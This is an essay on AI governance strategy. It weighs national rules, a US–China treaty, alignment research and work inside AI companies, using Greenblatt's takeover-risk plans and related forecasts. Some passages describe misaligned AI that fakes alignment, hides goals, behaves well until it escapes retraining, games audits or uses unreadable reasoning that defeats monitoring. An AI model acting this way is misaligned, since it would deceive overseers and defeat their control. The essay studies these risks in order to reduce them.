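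Whether national rules or an international agreement should come first depends on how much a rule would disadvantage a country that adopts it alone. Requiring incident reports, audits and chip inventories puts a country at little disadvantage, so the United States has no good reason to wait for China. The United States could lose its lead in a long slowdown, so a slowdown makes much more sense as part of an agreement.

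A legislature could get some of the benefits of both by passing a limit that takes effect only when rival countries adopt a comparable one. In 2007 EU leaders similarly promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, or by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. The others didn't do enough to trigger the higher target, but the EU kept the lower one. A conditional limit on AI could also fail to take effect, but rivals would at least know exactly what they would get by agreeing.

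### Do weak rules lead to strong ones?

The case for starting with national rules is much stronger if a mild law makes a strict one more likely. A mild law might do this by revealing frightening incidents, creating a regulator that can later take on more powers, or getting politicians used to regulating AI. But it could make a strict law less likely if legislators decide they have dealt with the problem. Campaigners who spend a year on a mild law also have one less year to spend on a strict one, though publicly supporting somebody else's bill takes almost no time.

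Psychologists have studied a similar question in individuals, which is whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. They call this the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, 17% of Californian householders agreed to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front yards. Among those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. In 1983 Beaman and colleagues combined 15 years of such experiments and found mixed evidence, with some results in the opposite direction. A legislature is also very different from a householder, since its members change and lobbyists work on them between votes.

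The short history of AI laws is mixed too. California's SB 53 was in one sense a first step toward stronger rules, because Illinois passed a similar law that also requires outside audits. A federal draft in June 2026 then copied some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word and would have given a federal agency power to set minimum standards. Such standards would matter because, according to Bullock, xAI has met California's requirements with a cursory safety plan.

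But SB 53 came after a stricter bill, SB 1047, had failed. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones became law, and that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before passing them. SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down hasn't returned in the newer state bills CSIS examined. This looks more like bargaining, in which a large request makes a smaller one seem reasonable.

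Events have probably mattered more than either process. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-sponsored the federal draft, said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the draft. A weak law's effect on later laws is therefore too uncertain to count on, so the law is worth having mainly for its direct effects, including any capacity it builds.

### Who should agree first?

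Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, thinks the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with", along with any countries they could easily sway. Scher and colleagues also start with the United States and China, and expect nearly all other countries to follow because of the pair's influence, the benefits of joining and, if necessary, sanctions. Other starting points are possible, and each changes who can prevent or undermine a deal.

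| First parties | Who could block it | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Either of them | Everyone else, including countries that make essential chip equipment |
| Democracies | The United States, since a deal without it would miss most frontier developers | China and other authoritarian states |
| Middle powers, such as Japan and the Netherlands | Neither superpower could veto it, but both could ignore it | The United States and China |
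| United Nations | Any permanent member of the Security Council, if the deal depended on a binding Council decision | No member state formally, though small ones may have little influence |

A coalition of democracies would be easier to form than a deal with China. The June draft directed federal agencies to seek alliances with friendly governments on AI research and technical standards. But if a coalition slowed down without China, it could gain only as much time as its lead over China allowed.

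Middle powers, countries that have some influence over AI but do not lead it, have more bargaining power than one would expect from their AI companies. CeSIA points out that Japan and the Netherlands control key parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. Using that power to force a slowdown would hurt their exporters and anger the United States, which both rely on for defence. Middle powers could more easily agree on common tests, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) shows how many governments might take part.

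The United Nations has the best claim to represent all countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) warns that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks are gaining momentum without most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. A deal between two superpowers would give those countries even less say, though they would still be expected to obey it. But most of them couldn't slow frontier AI development by signing an agreement. Ball's starting point seems the most practical for limiting that development, provided that other countries can join before the rules become hard to change.

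### A staged path to a treaty

Scher and colleagues sketch how the United States and China could build up to a treaty in six stages. They call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The next table separates what each country could do alone from what needs cooperation. The plan implies some of the national work but doesn't list it.

| Stage | National steps | Joint steps |
|---|---|---|
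| 1. Build trust | Track chips and AI research; start developing verification | Leaders' declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| 2. Communicate | Collect the information that will be shared | Secure channels; yearly confidential reports on important systems; advance notice of large training runs |
| 3. Negotiate | Prepare laws and regulators | Agree on limits and test ways of checking how chips are used |
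| 4. Apply the treaty | Find and consolidate chips; enforce limits on training and research | Inspections and shared decisions |
| 5. Prepare for superintelligence | Fund safety research and protect critical services | Share research; build a rapid-response system |
| 6. Build it safely | Apply the necessary safeguards | Keep the joint safety system running |

The two governments haven't followed this order. Their new incident channel belongs in the second stage, but they haven't announced the first-stage promise about cyberattacks. They did make a related promise in 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

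The next obstacle is partly domestic, because no federal law requires American developers to report large training runs in advance. Without such a law, the US government couldn't reliably give China the notice needed for the second stage. Scher and colleagues list confidential information sharing between laboratories and officials among the steps governments could take immediately.

The stages have no dates, but if each of the first three took a year, a treaty would begin in late 2029. In its November 2026 update, however, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. On that timeline, governments would have to work on several stages at once, and the national steps are the easiest to bring forward because they don't need a rival's consent.

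### The same dispute inside the United States

American states face a smaller version of this problem. They can regulate AI now, but a company may have to follow different rules in each state. Congress can override those rules with a single national law, a step known as pre-emption, much as a treaty might make different countries' rules more consistent.

Supporters of pre-emption want to avoid 50 sets of state rules. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), says a patchwork of state laws is especially hard on start-ups and that American companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win the AI race. This resembles the argument against adopting national rules before a treaty, but nobody can impose a common rule on the United States and China the way Congress can on the states.

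The danger is that Washington removes state rules before it has anything to replace them. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Bullock says would have put essentially nothing in their place. Trump's order then set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC has contested each of these moves and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws.

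The administration's order said that its proposed federal law should spare state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving some state authority, Biometric Update reports.

The June draft, by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, offered states a better deal. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would create federal rules for frontier developers and bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Bullock considered it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. It would have blocked laws that states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI could be far more dangerous, and he thought Congress might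 not update its own law in time.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), it would create uniform national rules on transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risks. The sponsors had narrowed the pre-emption during seven weeks of consultation, and Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

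Congress could instead set minimum standards and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage. This would protect people better if the first federal law turned out to be too weak, and states could keep trying out stricter rules. Companies would not get the single rulebook they want, but the three existing state laws on frontier AI are so similar that companies do not yet face a patchwork of very different rules.

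## Would the same effort reduce more risk in technical research or inside AI companies?

Passing a federal law or negotiating a treaty takes people and years that could go into alignment research or a company's safety team instead. To compare these options, we need estimates of how likely different futures are and how dangerous each would be. The few estimates that researchers have published are guesses, but they show what the choice depends on.

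### Five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five futures that differ in how hard governments and companies try to prevent an AI takeover. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on containing AI systems that might be misaligned.

| Plan | What happens | Extra time for safety work | Chance of this plan | Takeover risk under it | Contribution to total risk |
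|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries make a strong agreement and slow down together | About 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points |
| B | The US government secures a lead and spends it on safety | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% | 1.30 points |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% | 5.00 points |
| D | A small team does what it can inside a company that keeps racing | Little or none | 45% | 45% | 20.25 points |
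| E | Almost nobody tries | None | 15% | 75% | 11.25 points |

Each contribution is the chance of the plan multiplied by its takeover risk. Together they come to about 38%.

Under plan C, the leading company would build AI capable enough to take over safety research, then use its lead to check whether it could trust that AI with the job. Greenblatt expects the handover to be rushed and possibly "janky". Under plan D, the safety team would have limited compute and little support from management, and would try to get as much safety research as possible out of the company's AI before the AI took over the work.

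Greenblatt would focus on plans C and D, which together have a 70% chance of happening and account for two thirds of the total risk. People inside the companies matter most in both. Plan E is also very dangerous, but safety research does little good in a company that won't use it, so Greenblatt advises building political will there. Plan A contributes so little to the total risk that making it even safer would hardly help. Making it more likely could help a lot, though, and people who put international agreements first are trying to do that.

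### A point of probability against a tenth of the risk

Suppose campaigners raise the chance of plan A, a strong agreement, from 5% to 6%, and the chance of plan D falls by one percentage point. Takeover risk is 45% under plan D and 7% under plan A, so total risk falls by 0.38 percentage points.

If researchers cut the risk within plan D by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%, total risk would fall by about 2 percentage points (0.45 × 4.5), because plan D has a 45% chance of happening. To match that, campaigners would have to move 5.3 percentage points of probability from plan D to plan A, which would more than double the chance of an agreement.

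Research isn't necessarily the better choice, because cutting the risk by a tenth might be much harder than moving five points of probability. On Greenblatt's figures, a 1% cut in plan D's risk is worth about as much as moving half a point. Nobody has measured what extra researchers or campaigners could achieve, but if a hundred more researchers could make that cut and a hundred more campaigners could move a whole point, the campaigners would do almost twice as much good.

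Smaller political changes are also valuable. Moving a point of probability from plan E to plan D reduces risk by 0.30 points, about four fifths as much as moving it from D to A, and might only require persuading a few executives to give a safety team some compute. Moving a point from D to C reduces risk by 0.25 points. This is a good argument for working inside companies, because persuading executives doesn't require two governments to agree.

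### The odds published in 2026

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from a team that includes Greenblatt, came with new estimates, which Hamamoto reports. The risks in the next table are team member Eli Lifland's estimates for an attempt at each plan from early 2029. The chances are the range of estimates from five team members.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Takeover risk | Chance of this plan |
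|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down by itself | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but they weaken the case for national rules without an international agreement. A slowdown through domestic regulation is only five points less risky than one by the leading company alone. Domestic rules look better if the company wouldn't otherwise slow down, since moving from D to C+ cuts the risk by 20 points, though moving from D to A cuts it by 47.

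Greenblatt puts the takeover risk under plan C at about 20%, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put it at about 70%. But all five team members consider plan D the most likely single path. The AI Futures Project still thinks plan A is plausible enough to aim for.

Later that month, when employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, Kokotajlo revised his odds and became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely, according to thezvi. Lawfare later interviewed him about why he had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt plan A. 80,000 Hours, in its summary of his late-July interview, puts the chance of plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

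The letter may not have caused the whole change. A forecaster can become more hopeful after a letter because it changed people's minds or because it revealed what they already thought, and only the first is evidence of what another letter might achieve. If this one did move two percentage points of probability from plan D to plan A, it reduced risk by about 0.76 points on Greenblatt's original figures, as much as cutting plan D's risk by nearly 4%. That would be a large reduction for a few weeks of organising.

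### How the comparison changes

The size of the shift that matches a research advance follows from a short formula:

matching shift = share of plan D's risk removed × chance of plan D × risk under D ÷ (risk under D − risk under A)

The next table applies it to several sets of assumptions. Research removes a tenth of plan D's risk in every row except the last.

| Assumptions | Saved by moving one point from D to A | Saved by research | Matching shift from D to A |
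|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | 0.38 | 2.0 | 5.3 points |
| Lifland, July 2026 | 0.47 | 1.9 | 4.0 points |
| Kokotajlo, early July 2026 | 0.60 to 0.71 | 2.7 | 3.8 to 4.5 points |
| Greenblatt's 2025 figures, but half of all agreements collapse | 0.19 | 2.0 | 10.7 points |
| Greenblatt's 2025 figures, but plan D has only a 20% chance | 0.38 | 0.9 | 2.4 points |
| Greenblatt's 2025 figures, but research removes only a hundredth of the risk | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.5 points |

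Greenblatt puts the danger of racing at 45% and Kokotajlo puts it at 90%, yet their matching shifts are similar. If an agreement removes most of the risk, the danger of racing nearly cancels out of the formula, and the matching shift is a little more than a tenth of plan D's probability. People who disagree about whether to fund research or advocacy should therefore argue less about how dangerous AI is and more about what researchers and campaigners can achieve.

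Higher odds of an agreement make research for plan D less valuable, because the world is less likely to need it. They don't change the value of raising the odds by another percentage point, but they might change how hard that is. It could be easier if politicians are more willing to join an effort that looks likely to succeed, or harder if the remaining opponents are the most stubborn.

In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the *AI 2040* team put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50%. If a collapse left the world with plan D's risk, Greenblatt's 7% risk estimate for plan A would rise to 26%, close to Lifland's 28%. That probably overstates the risk after a collapse, since researchers would have had some extra years by then, but it shows why making an agreement last could matter as much as getting one signed.

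### Does plan B work if China keeps going?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA objects that Greenblatt's 13% risk estimate for plan B makes little sense if Chinese developers are close behind and don't slow down, because the United States couldn't spend one to three years on safety without losing its lead. Segerie's argument implies a risk of around 75%, as high as under plan E. Greenblatt briefly answered that the United States could sabotage Chinese AI companies.

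A 75% risk under plan B would raise the total risk from 38% to 44% and greatly strengthen the case for including China. Moving one percentage point of probability from plan B to plan A lowers the total risk by only 0.06 points on Greenblatt's figures, but by 0.68 on Segerie's. Segerie also asked Claude for an estimate and got 27%, though a chatbot's guess adds little to the argument. Lifland's later figure of 50%, for a plan that includes sabotage, is closer to Segerie's than to Greenblatt's.

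Segerie is also less worried about takeover than about what people might do with AI that obeys them. He puts the chance of extreme concentration of power, or of people gradually losing influence over their societies, at around 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover at around 10% after precautions. Alignment research does much less to prevent concentration of power than to prevent takeover, because a dictator would also want obedient AI.

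Counting this danger makes research look worse compared with campaigning. Lifland gives a 42% chance of a great future under plan A and 10% under plan D, so moving one percentage point of probability from plan D to plan A adds 0.32 points to the overall chance of a great future. Cutting plan D's takeover risk by a tenth would raise the chance of avoiding takeover from 25% to 32.5%. If the same share of futures without takeover turned out great, the chance of a great future under plan D would rise from 10% to 13%. Lifland gives plan D a 25% chance of happening, so that 3-point gain would add 0.75 points overall. Campaigners could match it by moving 2.3 points of probability from plan D to plan A, instead of the 4.0 they need when only takeover counts.

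### The case for technical research first

Supporters of technical research can also argue that rules depend on it. A law can order companies to use a safety method only if someone has invented one. If Congress required developers to prove that their most capable models were aligned, nobody could comply, and the law would amount to a ban. Some people want a ban, but those who want safe AI soon need researchers to find a way to prove alignment, or something close to it.

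Anthropic researchers have described a procedure that a regulator might one day require:

1. The developer audits a model for misalignment at several points in its training, using many methods at once. These include looking at the model's internal workings.
2. If an audit turns up a warning sign, such as a model pretending to share its developer's goals, researchers look for the approximate cause.
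3. They go back to a version from before the problem arose and train it again, using what they have learned.
4. They repeat this until the model appears aligned. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment seems out of reach.

A legislature could write these steps into law now, but their value depends on the quality of the audits. A developer that failed 20 audits and passed the 21st might have fixed the model or just trained it to pass. Better audits would make the same law much more useful.

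Research also doesn't need a government's permission. If a company discovers a cheap way to make models more honest, its rivals can copy it whether or not the US and China are negotiating. An expensive method is harder to spread, because a company that uses it falls behind its rivals. Regulation therefore helps most with methods that work but cost too much for a company to adopt alone.

### What researchers achieved in 2026

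AI systems have begun to speed up some of this research. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

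This is good evidence that AI can help when researchers know what the failure looks like and can measure it. An agent can then try many fixes overnight and keep those that improve the score. The evidence is weaker for large frontier models, and weaker still for failures that nobody has noticed.

Choosing what to work on seems harder for AI. In *TASTE*, also published in August, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50% on average and reach 60% about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

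Better models therefore don't automatically have better judgement about safety research, at least as these experts define it. The experts could be wrong too, since nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have worked. But if AI systems run thousands of experiments while people still have to choose the worthwhile ones, the people will become the bottleneck, and a few months of AI labour may produce much less than you'd expect from the number of agents.

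### Would the research finish in time?

Kokotajlo argues that alignment research will probably take years, even with help from AI that matches human experts. 80,000 Hours gives his reasons:

1. Some failures may stay hidden until it is too late. A capable, misaligned model might realise that its developer would retrain it and behave well until it no longer had to. Researchers can't simply fix each problem as it appears.
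2. Developers may change their basic methods several times on the way to superintelligence. Each change could undo earlier safety work and force them to stop and start again.
3. Safe training may be slower than unsafe training. A car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without, and aligned AI may likewise take more compute and time.

Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment without AI help, even in a decade. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years. But someone would first have to make them honest. Overall, he expects that developers won't solve alignment in time.

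The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. On this view, research can do little good until the race to build superintelligence is halted. Soares, quoted by thezvi, even doubts that security measures would work against self-improving superintelligence. Supporters of a halt also tend to think that AI is weakest at the kind of alignment research that matters most, and the *TASTE* results fit that view better than Chen and colleagues' results do.

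If they are right, research might remove only a hundredth of plan D's risk, and campaigners could match that by moving half a percentage point of probability. If Chen and colleagues' methods work on frontier models, research might remove much more than a tenth. The evidence from 2026 can't settle this because the answer depends on hidden failures.

The difference in resources is clearer. Hamamoto reports that *AI 2040* projects about 200 researcher-years of safety work under plan D and a million under plan A. Safety researchers would have compute equal to 500,000 H100 chips running for a year under plan D and 100 billion under plan A. The plan A figures assume extraordinary economic growth, which many economists doubt. Even if they are a hundred times too high, an agreement would provide 50 times as many researcher-years as a race.

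### Working inside the companies

Some of the easiest improvements may be inside AI companies. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that known methods would have prevented the July attack, OpenAI needed people to apply those methods and managers willing to wait while they did so, rather than a scientific breakthrough. A government inspector might also have insisted on this, but an employee is already there and knows how the systems work.

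An insider's influence depends on the employer, though. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never kept the promise. In Greenblatt's terms, a company can move from plan D towards plan C and back faster than a legislature can pass a bill.

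A new employee may also speed up the race. Making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways, but also easier to sell and more useful for building its successor. Work on containing agents or finding hidden goals seems less likely to speed up the race than work that makes models generally more obedient. Even on a safety team, the value of a job therefore depends on what the person would do there and who would otherwise do it.

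### Will society respond without special effort?

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) argued in late 2023 that people worried about AI often assume everyone else will ignore the danger until it is too late. He expected governments to regulate more strictly as AI became more powerful and voters more frightened. He cited Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit, which both came while AI was still doing little harm. He concluded that campaigners should worry less about whether regulation happens and more about its quality.

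He also gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Assuming AI transforms the world before 2035, he put the chance at 75–94%.

The US is moving towards what Barnett predicted but hasn't reached it. The state laws and opinion polls of 2026 show that he was right about people paying attention. But Trump revoked the executive order that Barnett cited, federal rules are still mostly voluntary, and California's law doesn't say how developers must look for deception.

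The state laws also took special effort. 80,000 Hours credits a small team of activists with helping to pass America's landmark AI safety laws. In 2023, some readers similarly objected to Barnett that people worried about AI deserved much of the credit for the first wave of rules. A forecast that society will respond doesn't establish how it would have responded without these people's efforts.

Timing is a bigger problem for his argument. A good law in 2034 would satisfy his prediction, but it could come more than five years after AI has taken over AI research. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo told the Senate in September 2026 that this had about a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028.

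Governments sometimes move much faster. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* notes that in 2020 they responded to Covid by closing businesses and handing out trillions of dollars, which had seemed unthinkable a few months earlier. This supports Barnett's view that a frightened society will act, and also his advice about quality, since officials who had planned in January would have made better decisions in March. His argument implies that campaigners should put less effort into raising the alarm and more into drafting laws, training regulators and building verification tools that a government could use at short notice.

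### What experts say and where the money goes

Surveys help only a little with this choice. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and about 70% said safety research should get more priority. The same year, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts about 50 possible safety practices for companies. Almost all agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit it. Neither survey asked people to divide a fixed budget between research, company safety teams and regulation, and many people who want more of all three would disagree about which to fund first.

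Both fields are small. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work. Both numbers have probably grown since. On those figures, another good person could still make a meaningful difference in either field.

Campaigners for AI regulation face richer opponents. Leading the Future, a political group backed by AI investors and executives, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. Nobody spends that much to make alignment research fail, but safety researchers have to keep up with developers who, according to Kokotajlo's Senate testimony, use around half of their compute to improve AI. He suggested cutting that share to about 10%, which would leave more compute for safety research and for customers.

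### How each option can help the others

Regulation could require companies to put resources into safety research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested, among other options, requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, to safety work that outsiders can see. Its definition of plan D assumes only that companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. Hamamoto notes that the group called its proposals tentative. A company could relabel ordinary product work as safety work, so outside evaluators would have to check what the compute was used for.

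An agreement could also preserve safety methods that companies would abandon in a race. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of bad intentions. A developer might get a faster or cheaper model by letting it reason in a form that nobody can read. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that companies would have no reason to rush into unreadable reasoning under an international deal, because safety would matter more than speed. Research that depends on readable reasoning is therefore worth more if companies have agreed to keep their models' reasoning readable.

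Research also helps agreements. Engineers have to build the devices that would let the United States and China check each other's data centres, and better tests for dangerous abilities would give both governments something to put in a treaty. An experiment showing that a frontier model hides its goals could do more to persuade a president than another year of lobbying. AI company employees are well placed to run such experiments because outsiders rarely get to study a model before its release.

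The options still compete for the same people. Someone who can find a hidden goal in a frontier model could work for Anthropic, a university or a government testing centre, and the government will usually pay least. If companies hire nearly everyone with that skill, a regulator with the power to block dangerous models may have no staff who can identify them.
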